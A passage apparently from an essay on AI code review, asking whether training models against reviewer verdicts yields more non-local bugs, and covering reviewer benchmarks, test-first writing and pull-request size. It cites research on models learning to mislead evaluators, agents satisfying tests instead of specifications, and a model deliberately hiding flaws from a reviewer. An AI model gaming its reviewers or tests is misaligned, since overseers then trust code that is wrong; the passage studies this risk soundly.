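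Two studies support parts of this argument. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates less accurate models because it accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. In an earlier study, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models on feedback that stood in for human approval. The models didn't get better at the task, but people who had only a few minutes to check an answer accepted wrong ones more often. This shows that training against a fallible judge can increase the judge's mistakes, but the evaluators were people, so it doesn't show that the same happens with today's reviewer models.

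Other results are more reassuring. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller ones. The larger models gained less when the two were similar, but on average they ended up more accurate than the smaller ones, so they hadn't simply copied the smaller models' mistakes. Sion and April warn that a coding agent may learn to satisfy its tests instead of the specification, but in their experiment every finished program also passed the hidden tests.

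So far, only reasoning supports the claim that rewarding a model for code that passes review produces more non-local bugs. To test it, researchers would have to train a model on a reviewer's verdicts and count the non-local bugs in its code before and after training, using a method that doesn't depend on the reviewer.

A model that deliberately hid a flaw could also take advantage of a reviewer's blind spots, but nothing in this argument requires intent.

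### Better reviewers, tests and smaller changes

Reviewers are improving quickly, as the CRBugBench scores show. Newer models also did better on the company's private code, where most bugs weren't visible in the diff, which suggests the progress isn't limited to easy bugs. Yang and colleagues don't report separate gains for non-local bugs, though. The reviewer a team uses may also be far from the best. In CR-Bench, Pereira and colleagues found that Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, detected only 8.1% of the known bugs, compared with about a third for the strongest systems.

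Better models also write better code, and the mistakes they still make may be harder to find. If both writing and reviewing improve, fewer bugs should reach users, but a larger share of those bugs could be non-local.

Tests can catch bugs that no reviewer notices. A test that deactivates an account and then tries to use it five minutes later would expose the stale permissions, even if the test's writer didn't know about the cache. But the author of the code often writes the tests too. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty programs by five models and had models write tests for them. Tests written after the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, while tests written without it caught 25%. The researchers chose faults that were hard to expose, so both figures are probably lower than they would be for ordinary bugs. The difference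 suggests that a model should write tests from the specification before it sees the code. For a billing test, the specification would still have to say that deactivated customers don't pay.

Keeping changes small should help too, because agents find fewer bugs in long diffs, but splitting a change can make a bug harder to see. The comparison between long and short diffs doesn't capture this effect, because it keeps the bug equally visible in both. Suppose one pull request adds `deactivate_account` and rewrites the billing loop without skipping inactive accounts. A reviewer can see both pieces of code in the same diff. If the author splits the work into two pull requests, each is easier to read, but neither diff contains both pieces.
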